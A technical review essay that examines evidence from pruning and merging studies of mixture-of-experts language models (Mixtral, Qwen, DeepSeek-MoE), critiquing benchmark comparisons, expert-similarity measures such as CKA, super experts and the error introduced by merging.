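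Another control would be to compare the sets of experts selected using two separate C4 samples. If those sets also differed often, much of the mismatch with MATH would come from near-ties between experts. Lu and colleagues varied the size of the C4 sample but reported only the scores. With six experts kept, the average score across eight tests was 63.93 with two passages and 63.94 with 256, and it varied by a few tenths of a point at sizes in between.

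They also didn't report scores on MMLU or the other general tests for the models pruned with MATH. The experiment therefore shows that choosing experts using mathematical data helps with mathematics, but not how much it hurts performance on other tasks, which we would need to know to establish a double dissociation.

The gap nearly closed after more training. Lu and colleagues tuned all the weights of the full and pruned models for 900 steps on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions. They then tested the models without worked examples in the prompt.

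| Base model | GSM8K before tuning | GSM8K after | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experts | 58.61 | 81.35 | 34.86 |
| 6 kept, C4 search | 41.02 | 79.53 | 32.48 |
| 6 kept, MATH search | 51.25 | 79.53 | 33.58 |

After training on MetaMathQA, the deficit on GSM8K shrank from 17.6 points to 1.8, and the search method used to choose the experts no longer mattered for this test. The deleted experts were therefore not needed for a high GSM8K score. But the full model gained almost 23 points from the same training, so much of the ability it then showed on the test was new. The pruned models may have learned their arithmetic from the training too, in which case their recovery would be poor evidence that the surviving experts already held the same knowledge as the deleted ones. Lu and colleagues tuned models with six and seven experts per layer but none with four, where pruning does the most harm.

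### Tests of Mixtral in 2026

In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) removed one expert per layer at a time, filling in the steps that the 2024 study skipped. They briefly tuned Mixtral-Instruct on general instructions using small add-on weights. The router's matrix has one row for each expert, and they recorded how much each row's length changed during tuning. They then discarded the add-on weights and deleted from the original model the experts whose row lengths had changed least.

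| Experts deleted per layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.25 | 52.08 | 40.03 | 27.29 | 12.05 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.10 | 54.52 | 52.39 | 51.11 | 46.59 |
| BoolQ | 83.70 | 77.30 | 81.80 | 81.40 | 62.10 |

Removing one expert from each layer, 32 in total, raised the GSM8K score by 0.83 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4. Removing three more per layer cut the score from 52.08 to 12.05. ARC-Challenge lost only 7.5 points over the whole range, a retention of 74%, which happens to match the C4 search's result on the base model. The 2024 finding that GSM8K scores fall earlier and more steeply than multiple-choice science scores therefore holds for a quite different way of choosing experts.

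Janati and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a small set of experts that deeper pruning eventually removes, but general damage to the model could also explain the results. After the first deletion, each further one lowered the score by 12 to 15 points, so no single step seems to have removed a crucial group. Errors accumulating over 100 tokens would produce the same curve if the fatal-error rate per token were about 0.25%, 0.6% and 1.4% with two, three and four experts removed. These rates slightly more than double with each deletion, as one might expect from general damage.

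The BoolQ results suggest that multiple-choice scores are not always robust to dropping experts. BoolQ's answers are in the passage, so a model needs little stored knowledge to do well. With Lu and colleagues' search, the pruned model kept 89% of its above-chance performance on BoolQ, but here its accuracy fell to 62.10%. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about the same.

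Janati and colleagues' main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and more reasoning. Its results put the apparent advantage of random deletion on MMLU in doubt. With one expert deleted per layer, random deletion still did slightly better than their method (41.94 against 40.18, from an original 44.83). With two or three deleted, the methods were within 2.2 points of each other, about as much as results vary between repeated runs. With four deleted, random deletion scored 16.31 and their method 27.54. Random deletion thus kept 18% of the original model's above-chance score and their method kept 50%, so the choice of experts clearly matters when half are removed. Since MMLU-Pro tests both knowledge and multi-step reasoning, the drop could reflect a loss of either.

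In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) reran the exhaustive search and random deletion on the base model five times each. They calibrated on correct solutions that Mixtral itself had written to GSM8K's training problems. They also tested MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, calibrating on other MBPP problems. The ± figures are standard errors.

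| | GSM8K, 6 kept | GSM8K, 4 kept | MBPP, 6 kept | MBPP, 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.15 ± 2.13 | 3.08 ± 1.44 | 40.25 ± 0.66 | 7.74 ± 4.68 |
| Exhaustive search | 24.96 ± 0.06 | 11.96 ± 0.47 | 43.87 ± 0.47 | 28.53 ± 0.47 |
| Original model | 47.61 | 47.61 | 59.34 | 59.34 |

The rerun shows that the near-total loss of GSM8K performance under random halving was not due to one unlucky draw. It is the first solid repetition of Lu and colleagues' result. Janati and colleagues cite *DiEP*, a 2025 pruning method by Bai and colleagues, for a random score of 0.68, but that exactly matches Lu and colleagues' figure and so is probably the same measurement. Losing expert 3 can't explain the whole drop either. The five scores in the rerun add up to only about 15, so unless every draw removed expert 3, the models that kept it also did very badly.

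The standard errors also show how much scores vary by chance from one draw to the next. With six experts kept, a standard error of 2.13 over five runs means that individual GSM8K scores typically lay almost five points from their average. MMLU scores may vary less, but the two-point margins of 2024 look unreliable given a spread this large. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues didn't test MMLU, so nobody has yet repeated the comparison that makes the knowledge it tests seem spread across many experts.

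The search itself did considerably worse in the rerun. With four experts kept, it retained 25% of the original GSM8K score, compared with 63% in the 2024 study when the calibration text came from MATH and 42% when it came from C4. The rerun took its calibration text from GSM8K, which should have suited the test better. The original models' scores differ by 11 points between the two studies, so the test set-ups weren't the same, and neither study isolates the cause of the discrepancy. The 63% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much mathematical ability half of Mixtral's experts can support.

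A good multiple-choice average also does not carry over to written solutions. *DiEP* lets the number of deleted experts vary by layer, and its abstract reports that the method retains about 92% of Mixtral's original performance. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reran the method with half the experts removed, the pruned model scored 10.19 on GSM8K and 16.54 on MBPP, or 21% and 28% of the original scores.

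Router selection frequency was an even worse guide to which experts to delete. Deleting the two least-used experts in each layer reduced the GSM8K score to 8.96, well below the random result, and deleting the four least-used reduced it only slightly further, to 8.75. A rarely selected expert with an outsized effect would explain this, and Mixtral has at least one expert with an outsized effect, expert 3.

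Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also developed a selection method that approximates the exhaustive search by adjusting a continuous weight for each expert. On Mixtral it did little better than the search, with its two main versions scoring between 12.89 and 14.04 on GSM8K when four experts were kept. Adjusting the surviving experts' own weights afterwards made a large difference. They did this layer by layer, bringing each pruned layer's output closer to the original layer's output on the calibration text while keeping the router fixed. GSM8K scores more than doubled, to between 28.16 and 30.42, and MBPP rose from about 29 to 39.

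Half of Mixtral's experts can therefore perform much better on mathematics than one-shot pruning suggests. But this adjustment trained the remaining experts to match the intact layer's output, which included the deleted experts' contributions, and it used the same kind of problems as the test. The improvement shows that the remaining experts had the capacity to learn the deleted experts' work, but not how much of it they could already do before the deletion.

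## Similar experts and replaceable experts

Comparing the experts in the intact model is one way to find out how much of an expert's work the others can already do. If two experts give the same outputs for the same tokens, one of them seems redundant.

Being similar and being replaceable are different properties. Two experts are similar if they compute nearly the same thing from the same input. A replaceable expert need not resemble any other, because several others together may supply its contribution, as in the hypothetical layer that spread every fact over four experts. An expert that closely resembles another may still be hard to replace, because after the deletion the router may not send its tokens to the similar expert.

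### Comparing experts token by token

A common measure of similarity is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To apply it to Mixtral, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, bypassed the router and gave every expert in a layer the same 32 samples of text from C4. Comparing two experts then takes three steps:

1. Centre the outputs. Subtract each expert's average output from its output for every token, which leaves only the differences between tokens.
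2. For each expert, make a table with one row and one column per token. Each entry is the dot product of the centred outputs for two tokens. A large positive entry means that the expert treats the two tokens alike.
3. Compare the two tables entry by entry.

If *K* and *L* are the tables of the two experts, and *a* and *b* stand for tokens, the score is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

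It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. (The 2024 paper prints the formula without the square roots, presumably by mistake, since an expert would then not generally score 1 against itself.)

Suppose three experts each turn a token into a single number.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | −10 | 4 |
| Lyon | 4 | −10 | 1 |
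| Tokyo | 1 | 20 | 4 |

After centring, A's outputs are 1, 1 and −2, B's are −10, −10 and 20, and C's are 1, −2 and 1. A and B both treat Paris and Lyon alike and set Tokyo apart, so their CKA is 1. C groups Paris with Tokyo, and its CKA with A is only 0.25. Yet B would be a bad substitute for A, because its outputs vary in the opposite direction and are up to twenty times as large. CKA ignores size and direction by design, because it is meant to detect whether two networks organize their inputs in the same way, but a replacement expert has to produce the right values.

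In Mixtral's first layer, experts 2 to 5 all had similarity scores above 0.7 with one another. Zhang and colleagues inferred that removing one of them would probably do little harm. Similarity did prove useful for choosing which experts to remove. They sorted each layer's experts into six groups of similar ones and kept only the expert in each group that the router selected most often. The average of seven benchmark scores, four of them from parts of MMLU, fell from 66.0 to 62.6. It fell to 59.9 when they chose the six experts with Lu and colleagues' search, and to 54.1 when they kept the six that the router selected most often.

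This is reasonable evidence that deleting an expert tends to hurt performance less when another expert is similar to it, but much weaker evidence that the two hold the same facts. A CKA score summarizes all the tokens in the sample, and few of them depend on any particular fact, so two experts could handle grammar and common phrases similarly yet share no facts.

High scores can also arise without learning. If two experts only multiplied the input by different random matrices, each would roughly preserve which tokens were close together in the input, so their tables would be similar and their CKA would be high. A score of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the score of untrained experts on the same tokens.

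The choice of tokens also matters. When Zhang and colleagues looked for similar experts using random inputs instead of C4, the pruned model failed. Even with real text, a CKA score includes tokens that the router would never send to either expert, because every expert receives every token when the score is computed. Whether one expert can replace another depends on how it handles the tokens the deleted expert used to process.

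### Experts with a common origin

Experts may also be alike because of how their training began. Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense model by starting every expert from the dense model's weights and then training further. If they copy the whole feed-forward network into each expert, all the experts in a layer begin with a CKA of 1, and any similarity after further training may be left over from that shared start.

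Qwen2-57B-A14B began from a dense model in this way, according to Zhang and colleagues, while DeepSeek-MoE-16B began from random weights. They suggest this is one reason DeepSeek-MoE lost more performance when they removed a quarter of its experts. DeepSeek-MoE also has shared experts, which could let its other experts differ more from one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

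They don't say how Mixtral's experts were initialized, and the question remains open. The answer affects what the scores above 0.7 mean. If the experts started as copies of a trained network, they all started with its knowledge, and some of that may survive. That overlap would result from how Mistral AI built the model, so it would not support Pan and colleagues' idea that several experts each learn the same common knowledge. If the experts instead started from the same random numbers, they could remain alike for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

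### Measures that disagree

Whether experts look similar depends heavily on what one compares. Researchers have reported figures from nearly 1 down to about 0.1:

| Measure | What it compares | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Which tokens each expert treats alike | Mixtral 8x7B | Above 0.7 for several first-layer pairs |
| Profile similarity | When the router selects each expert | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.91 on average |
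| Weight-subspace overlap | The main directions of each expert's weights | ZAYA1-8B | 0.09 to 0.10 on average |

The profiles come from *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (Tsao, Lin and Wang, 2026). Tsao and colleagues recorded which experts the router selected while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved mathematics problems, and summarized each expert in 14 numbers. Four numbers give the share of the expert's selections that fell in each type of step: setting up the problem, adding or subtracting, multiplying or dividing, and everything else. The other ten give the share that fell in each tenth of the solution. They compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. In each of the 40 layers, the average similarity over all pairs of experts was between 0.886 and 0.949. They concluded that the vast majority of the 256 experts in each layer are near-duplicates.

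The profiles can't support that conclusion, because they record only when an expert runs, not what it computes. An expert that links Paris to France and one that links Tokyo to Japan would have identical profiles if both ran mostly while the model was setting up a problem.

A profile of fourteen numbers also hides large differences in use. Suppose one expert has 30% of its selections in addition steps and 15% in multiplication steps, and another has the reverse. Both have 40% in other steps and 15% in setting up, and their selections are spread evenly over the solution. If the two parts of the profile count equally, the similarity is still about 0.96. High scores are nearly unavoidable because all the numbers are positive and every expert serves the same mixture of text.

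Tsao and colleagues then switched off experts with close matches, except the 10% of experts that the router selected most often. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.6% to 91.9% with 10% of the experts off, and to 75.7% with 20% off. The first result fits the claim that these experts are near-duplicates, but the second is a larger loss than that claim would suggest. Without a comparison to switching off the same number of experts at random, it is hard to tell whether matching the profiles helped at all.

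Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, compared weights instead. ZAYA1-8B, a model from the American company Zyphra, has 16 experts per layer and runs one of them for each token. For each expert, they found the 128 directions, out of a possible 2,048, to which its input weights respond most strongly. They did the same for the directions in which its output weights mainly write. The overlap between experts *i* and *j* is

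$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{128}\lVert Q_i^{\top}Q_j\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $Q_i$ are expert *i*'s 128 directions and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. Experts with the same 128 directions score 1. Random directions score 128/2,048, or 0.0625, on average.

The average score was 0.090 for inputs and 0.099 for outputs. Two experts would score about 0.09 if they shared exactly four of their 128 directions and the rest were random. Three other models scored between 0.085 and 0.133, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model from the same family as the one whose profiles looked very similar.

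These low figures don't show that the experts hold different facts. The 128 directions account for only 18% to 39% of the squared size of the weights, depending on the model and whether inputs or outputs are measured, so the weights for a shared fact could lie mostly outside them. The measure also doesn't capture how an expert connects its inputs to its outputs. Two experts could have identical input and output directions even if one links Paris to France and the other links Paris to Japan. Washbourne and colleagues use the figures only to check that training hadn't made ZAYA1-8B's experts unusually alike.

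Even two ways of comparing the same weights can lead to very different choices about which experts to merge. Zhang and colleagues tried listing each expert's weights in order and comparing the lists. This comparison depends on the order of the neurons, although reordering them leaves the expert's output unchanged. They also tried multiplying each expert's weight matrices together first, which removes this dependence. They used each method to merge experts in Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of Mixtral 8x7B, leaving six per layer. The average score was 35.3 with the first method, close to chance, and 67.6 with the second, compared with 70.4 for the unpruned model.

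### Similarity in different layers

Researchers also disagree about where in the model the most similar experts are. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found them in the first and last few layers of Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B, with more varied experts in between. Two years later, the same lead author and a mostly different team reported that similarity was generally lower in the earlier layers than in the later ones, in both Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-MoE. This is from Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?*

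The later paper rescales the scores so that each model's least similar layer gets 0 and its most similar layer gets 1. A layer that scores 0 could still contain very similar experts. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the layers, so it can't explain the disagreement. A different choice of similarity measure might explain it, since the paper allows several.

The 2026 team used the scores to remove more experts from layers where they were more alike. The final layer of DeepSeek-MoE scored far higher than the rest, but removing too many experts from a few such layers could make the whole model fail, so the team had to limit how unevenly it spread the removals across layers. High similarity among a layer's experts therefore does not guarantee that they are replaceable.

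With the rule, Mixtral 8x22B had an average score of 68.2 after an average of two experts per layer were removed, and 62.6 after four. The older method, with the same number removed from every layer, scored 67.0 and 61.1. But the 2024 paper also reports a version of the older method that compares weights, which scored 67.6 and 62.6. Knowing which layers have the most similar experts therefore seems to have added little or nothing on this model.

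In *META EXPERT*, Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for redundancy between layers by training models in which every layer could draw on a common pool of experts. These models matched the loss of ordinary models with 70% to 80% as many experts, which suggests that giving each layer its own experts wastes some capacity. The result doesn't show that the layers of an ordinary model hold copies of the same facts, because a common pool also changes what each expert learns.

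Hua and colleagues' redundancy score is poorly suited to finding duplicate experts. They describe it as a form of CKA, but their formula compares experts by which of their output numbers vary together, ignoring which token produced each output. If two experts swapped their outputs for Paris and Tokyo but otherwise matched, the score would still count them as identical. The score also didn't reliably track performance. Dividing the common pool into two raised the redundancy score but slightly improved the loss, and Hua and colleagues don't explain why.

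### Why the damage depends on the survivors

None of these measures accounts for how a layer changes after it loses an expert. The remaining gate weights grow, and refill may bring in an expert the router hadn't selected. Song and Zheng based their pruning method, RAZOR, on these effects.

They first show that the size of an expert's output is a poor predictor of the damage from deleting it. For example, three selected experts with equal gate weights might each output a single number. If the numbers are 8, 3 and 10, the layer outputs their average, 7, and if they are 8, 3 and −10, it outputs 0.33. The table shows how much the layer's output changes when one expert is deleted and no other replaces it.

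| Expert deleted | Outputs 8, 3, 10 | Outputs 8, 3, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that outputs 8 | 0.50 | 3.83 |
| The one that outputs 3 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| The one that outputs 10 or −10 | 1.50 | 5.17 |

The gate weights and output sizes are the same in both cases, but the least harmful deletion is different. Any rule that uses only gate weights and output sizes must choose the same expert both times, so it will be wrong at least once. REAP, an earlier pruning method, is one such rule. It scores each expert by multiplying the size of its output by its gate weight and averaging over the tokens sent to that expert. It would delete the expert that outputs 3, which is the most harmful of the three choices when the other outputs are 8 and 10.

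In a real layer another expert usually does take the vacant place. If expert *i* goes and expert *r* replaces it, the layer's output moves by

$$\text{change}=\frac{\lVert g_i(E_i-y)-g_r(E_r-y)\rVert}{1-g_i+g_r}$$

As before, *y* is the layer's original output. The replacement's weight $g_r$ is on the same scale as the original gate weights. The damage is small if the deleted expert's deviation from *y*, multiplied by its weight, nearly equals the replacement's deviation multiplied by $g_r$, because the second product is subtracted from the first.

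Under the formula, even an exact copy of a deleted expert can change the layer's output, and a perfect replacement may compute something quite different. In the four-expert layer from earlier, deleting C moved the output by 1.20 if nothing replaced it and by 0.83 if B replaced it with an output of (1, 1). If B were an exact copy of C and also output (0, 2), the layer's output would still move by 0.67, because the router scored B lower than C and gives it less weight. To leave the layer's output unchanged, B would have to output about (−5.0, 4.5), which is very different from C's output.

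Song and Zheng tested RAZOR against simpler rules on GLM-4.7-Flash, which runs 4 of its 64 experts for each token, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256. The results are averages over nine tests, mostly of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Rule for choosing experts | GLM, 25% deleted | GLM, 50% deleted | Qwen3.6, 25% deleted | Qwen3.6, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 44.8 | 44.8 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
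| How often the router selects them | 40.4 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| REAP | 42.4 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| RAZOR, ignoring refill | 43.2 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 57.6 |
| RAZOR | 44.5 | 40.1 | 62.1 | 58.7 |

RAZOR beat REAP by 2.1 to 5.6 points. Part of this gain may come from a different way of averaging over tokens. But the two versions of RAZOR average in the same way, and the one that accounts for the replacement expert scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than the other. How the surviving experts fill a removed expert's place therefore matters in real models as well as in three-number examples.

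After RAZOR deleted a quarter of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts, the model scored 77.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 76.3 before. By contrast, Qwen3.5's score on easier mathematics fell 18 points after a fifth of its experts, chosen by their profiles, were removed. The models and tests differ, but both models have 256 experts per layer and run 8 of them, so a model of this design can probably lose many experts with little harm if the method picks the right ones.

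### Deleting several experts at once

RAZOR's formula is exact when one expert is deleted from one layer and the input is unchanged. In practice, pruning deletes many experts together, so a replacement assumed in the formula may be deleted too.

In the earlier example, three experts output 8, 3 and 10. Deleting only one of them changes the layer's output by 0.5, 2 and 1.5 respectively. Someone who wanted to delete two would pick the experts that output 8 and 10, because deleting either one changes the output less than deleting the expert that outputs 3.

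| Experts deleted | Sum of the separate effects | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 8 and 10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 and 10 | 3.5 | 1 |

That is the worst pair to delete. The best pair is 3 and 10, the two experts that did the most harm when deleted separately. They lie on opposite sides of the average, so deleting both changes it little.

The interaction between two experts is the gap between the two columns:

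$$I_{ij}=D_{ij}-D_i-D_j$$

Here $D_i$ is the damage from deleting expert *i* alone, and $D_{ij}$ is the damage from deleting *i* and *j* together. The interaction is +2 for experts 8 and 10. A positive value means that when only one of the two was deleted, the remaining expert compensated for the loss of the other. For experts 3 and 10 the interaction is −2.5, and a negative value means that the effects of the two deletions partly cancel out.

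Higher-order pruning of experts (HOPE), the joint method that Alex M. proposed in 2026, adds interaction terms to the scores of single experts, so the value of keeping one expert depends on which others stay. Its average rank was better than those of the rival methods, which suggests that the interaction terms help, but ranks don't show how large the advantage was.

The arithmetic gives another reason not to treat interaction as a sign that experts are copies. The experts that output 8 and 10 have a strong positive interaction only because the layer averages their outputs. A real layer's gate weights can have the same effect, so two experts can seem to back each other up on a given token without sharing any stored facts.

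### Super experts

It is hardest to infer what knowledge an expert holds from the damage caused by removing it when the expert is one of a handful that the model needs to function. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper that identified expert 3 in layer 1 of Mixtral, reports an even more extreme example in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Deleting three particular experts raised the model's perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while deleting three others raised it only to 8.71.

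Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Removing three of the model's 6,144 experts lowered that probability from about 11.5% to 1.7%. Those three experts contain about 14 million of the model's 30.5 billion parameters.

The paper proposes the same explanation as for Mixtral, a disruption of attention. A super expert produces extremely large values for a few tokens, often the first in a text. These values pass through the later layers, where they mark those tokens for the attention heads. A head must divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it, even when none of them is relevant, so models learn to put the surplus on a marked token that contributes almost nothing to the result. Without the extreme values, the heads spread their surplus over ordinary tokens, and irrelevant information affects how the model processes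 nearly everything it reads.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Mixtral fit the claim that such experts exist. Working one layer at a time, they deleted each pair of experts in turn and ran MMLU after each deletion. Deleting most pairs made little difference, but the model could fail completely when the pair included the fourth expert in layer 1, which is the same expert 3 when counting from zero.

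An expert of this kind is easy to miss when the damage is averaged over tokens. If deleting one expert moves the layer's output by 100 for one token in a thousand and not at all for the rest, while deleting another moves it by 1 for every token, the averages are 0.1 and 1, so the first expert looks ten times less important. RAZOR instead takes the root mean square, the square root of the average of the squared values. This gives about 3.2 and 1, so the first expert ranks higher. This may partly explain why RAZOR does well, though Song and Zheng chose the root mean square because it worked in practice.

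As with Mixtral's expert 3, the damage doesn't show how many facts the expert stored. If the proposed mechanism is right, a super expert's essential contribution is a signal that stays much the same whatever the text is about, and the facts in other experts may be intact. One could test this by replacing the super expert's output for the landmark tokens with a fixed set of large values. Those values would carry no facts, so if they restored most of the model's performance, lost facts could not have caused most of the damage.

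The harmless deletion also doesn't show whether facts were lost. Suppose the three ordinary experts held facts that matter for only one token in 10,000, and deleting the experts made the correct token about 22,000 times less likely in each of those places. The average loss would rise by only 0.001, and perplexity would go from 8.70 to 8.71.

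## Merging experts and what it shows about shared knowledge

Merging experts seems to be a more direct way to find duplicated knowledge than deleting them, because averaging two sets of weights changes nothing if they are identical but should damage both if they are unrelated. If averaging two experts into one doesn't hurt the model's performance, they may have held the same knowledge.

However, merging involves more than averaging a pair of experts. Researchers also choose which experts to combine, rearrange their neurons, redirect their tokens and sometimes train the model again afterwards. Each of these steps can make a merge succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the knowledge stored in the experts.

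### Aligning, grouping and averaging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Merge, Then Compress*, developed an early method called M-SMoE. It has four steps:

1. Align the neurons. The method reorders each expert's neurons so that its weights lie as close as possible to those of a reference expert in the same layer.
2. Choose the dominant experts, which are those the router selects most often on a sample of training data. The choice covers the whole model, so some layers keep more experts than others.
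3. Assign every other expert to the dominant expert in its layer whose router scores rise and fall most nearly with its own.
4. Average the weights within each group, counting each expert in proportion to how often the router selected it.

Alignment matters because merging without it can garble facts even when both experts store exactly the same ones. Suppose two experts each have one neuron that writes "France" when it detects Paris and another that writes "Japan" when it detects Tokyo, but the neurons are in the opposite order. Without alignment, both neurons of the averaged expert respond half as strongly to either city and write an equal blend of the two countries. Given Paris, the merged expert outputs half of "France" and half of "Japan".

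The router keeps its original scores. A token that would have gone to any member of a group now goes to the merged expert. If the router selects two members for the same token, the merged expert gets the sum of their gate weights.

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on a Switch Transformer, a Google model with 32 experts per layer, which they reduced to an average of eight. They left the first mixture-of-experts layer unchanged because merging it did much more harm than merging later ones. After merging, they trained the model on each task and to imitate the full model's outputs. The table compares the result with a dense model that has about a ninth of the parameters, with merging in random groups, and with deleting the non-dominant experts instead of merging them.

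| Task | Dense model | Full model | M-SMoE | Random groups | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 63.65 | 65.39 | 65.66 | 64.97 | 64.80 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 88.97 | 90.20 | 90.69 | 89.95 | 88.97 |
| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | 74.25 | 76.19 | 75.57 | 74.69 | 75.13 |
| COPA (picking a cause or effect) | 58.00 | 68.00 | 68.00 | 62.00 | 63.00 |

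M-SMoE removed three quarters of the experts and matched or beat the full model on three of these four tasks. The other columns weaken this result as evidence of duplication. If the merge worked because the grouped experts held the same knowledge, merging random groups should have scored much lower, but on three tasks it did less than a point worse. The gap was larger on COPA, but it may be only six questions, since all the COPA scores are whole numbers, as they would be on a test of 100 questions.

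The dense model's scores are also close to the full model's, so most of these tests could reveal only a small loss. The same is true of HotpotQA, which Li and colleagues used to test stored knowledge. The dense model scored 66.13, the full model 67.55 and the merged model 67.91. The later training also helped the merged model, whose SQuAD score without the imitation part was 63.25, slightly below the dense model's.

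### Merging without further training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering*, dropped the training and changed how experts are grouped. Their method, HC-SMoE, runs every expert on every token of a C4 sample and records each expert's average output. Each expert starts in its own group. The method joins the two closest groups, recalculates the distances and repeats until the desired number of groups remains. It then averages the expert weights within each group, giving more weight to experts that are selected more often, and redirects tokens as M-SMoE does.

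An average output is a crude summary of what an expert does. An expert that outputs "France" for Paris and "Japan" for Tokyo has the same average as one that does the reverse, if both cities are equally common. Still, the groups worked much better than M-SMoE's. The scores below are averages over the eight multiple-choice tests that Lu and colleagues used, where guessing would score about 34.4.

| Model and experts kept per layer | Original | Best pruning method | M-SMoE | HC-SMoE |
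|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 45 of 60 | 60.08 | 55.02 | 53.50 | 57.16 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 30 of 60 | 60.08 | 45.28 | 32.21 | 52.23 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 6 of 8 | 67.48 | 63.63 | 41.59 | 64.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 of 8 | 67.48 | 57.28 | 32.51 | 57.29 |

With half as many experts and no further training, M-SMoE did no better than guessing. HC-SMoE kept 69% of Qwen1.5-MoE's above-chance performance, against 42% for the best pruning method. On Mixtral, it only tied with the pruning method, Lu and colleagues' exhaustive search. That search is impractical with 60 experts per layer, so on Qwen1.5-MoE Chen and colleagues tried only a random sample of the possible sets of experts. Much of HC-SMoE's lead on Qwen1.5-MoE may therefore be due to the weakness of the pruning methods it was compared with.

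The rule for averaging the weights hardly mattered. With half of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts removed, three rules gave average scores between 52.08 and 52.40. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the experts within each group.

Another possible reason is the way HC-SMoE groups experts. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the pruning method REAP, found that HC-SMoE leaves many experts in groups of one and puts most of the rest into a few very large groups. In the extreme case, a layer cut from 128 experts to 64 has 63 unchanged experts and one average of the other 65, which is close to deleting those 65 and adding a filler. The averaging rule has no effect on an expert in a group of one, and an average of 65 experts may be nearly useless under any rule.

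The huge groups also seem to be necessary. When Lasby and colleagues used M-SMoE to halve the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and capped groups at 32 experts, coding scores fell a lot. If most experts had a close duplicate in their own layer, merging a layer's 128 experts in pairs should cause little loss. Multiple-choice scores, however, stayed stable down to a cap of four.

### The error of a fixed mixture

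Lasby and colleagues argue that merging has an unavoidable cost, because the router can no longer adjust the balance between the merged experts. When experts *i* and *j* both run, their joint contribution to the layer's output is

$$g_iE_i+g_jE_j=(g_i+g_j)\bigl(rE_i+(1-r)E_j\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}$$

The mixing ratio *r* is expert *i*'s share of the pair's total gate weight, and it changes from token to token. It is 1 when only expert *i* runs and 0 when only expert *j* runs.

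A merged expert has one fixed set of weights. Lasby and colleagues approximate its output as $\alpha E_i+(1-\alpha)E_j$, where α is the same for every token. Multiplying this by the summed gate weight and subtracting it from the original contribution leaves an error of

$$(g_i+g_j)(r-\alpha)(E_i-E_j)$$

To get the average squared error, square each factor and average over tokens. If the three factors are roughly unrelated, the average of their product is about the product of their averages. The best choice of α is then the average of *r*, and what remains of the middle factor is the variance of *r*:

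$$\text{error}\approx\operatorname{mean}\left[(g_i+g_j)^2\right]\times\operatorname{Var}[r]\times\operatorname{mean}\left[\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert^2\right]$$

For example, if a layer has only two experts and both always run, their gate weights add up to 1. If *r* is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the rest, its average is 0.5 and it is always 0.4 away from that average, so its variance is 0.16. If the squared distance between the two experts' outputs is 1 for every token, the best merged expert has an error of 0.16.

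Only the last factor in the formula depends on whether the experts are alike, and the error is also zero if *r* never changes. For example, if two experts always ran in a seven-to-three proportion, a fixed mixture in that proportion would reproduce their joint output exactly, even if they held entirely different facts. A harmless merge therefore does not show that the experts shared knowledge.

Merging a rarely used expert into a busy one also adds little to the average error. If the router never selects both experts for the same token, *r* is always 1 or 0, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the pair's tokens that go to expert *i*. The variance is 0.25 when the tokens are split equally but only about 0.05 when 95% go to one expert. In that case, however, the mixture is 95% the busy expert, so tokens routed to the rarely used expert lose nearly everything that expert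 contributed.

Lasby and colleagues expect merging to do worst in models with many small experts, whose routing they describe as highly variable. But the variance of *r* may not be what distinguishes these models. If routers selected experts at random, about 97% of the tokens that reach either expert in a given pair would reach only one of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about 92% would in Mixtral. The variance would be close to its maximum in both. Llama-4-Scout selects a single routed expert per token, so *r* can only be 0 or 1. Yet with a quarter of its experts removed, it scored 51.1 on coding after merging with M-SMoE and 47.3 after pruning with REAP, compared with 52.2 for the full model.

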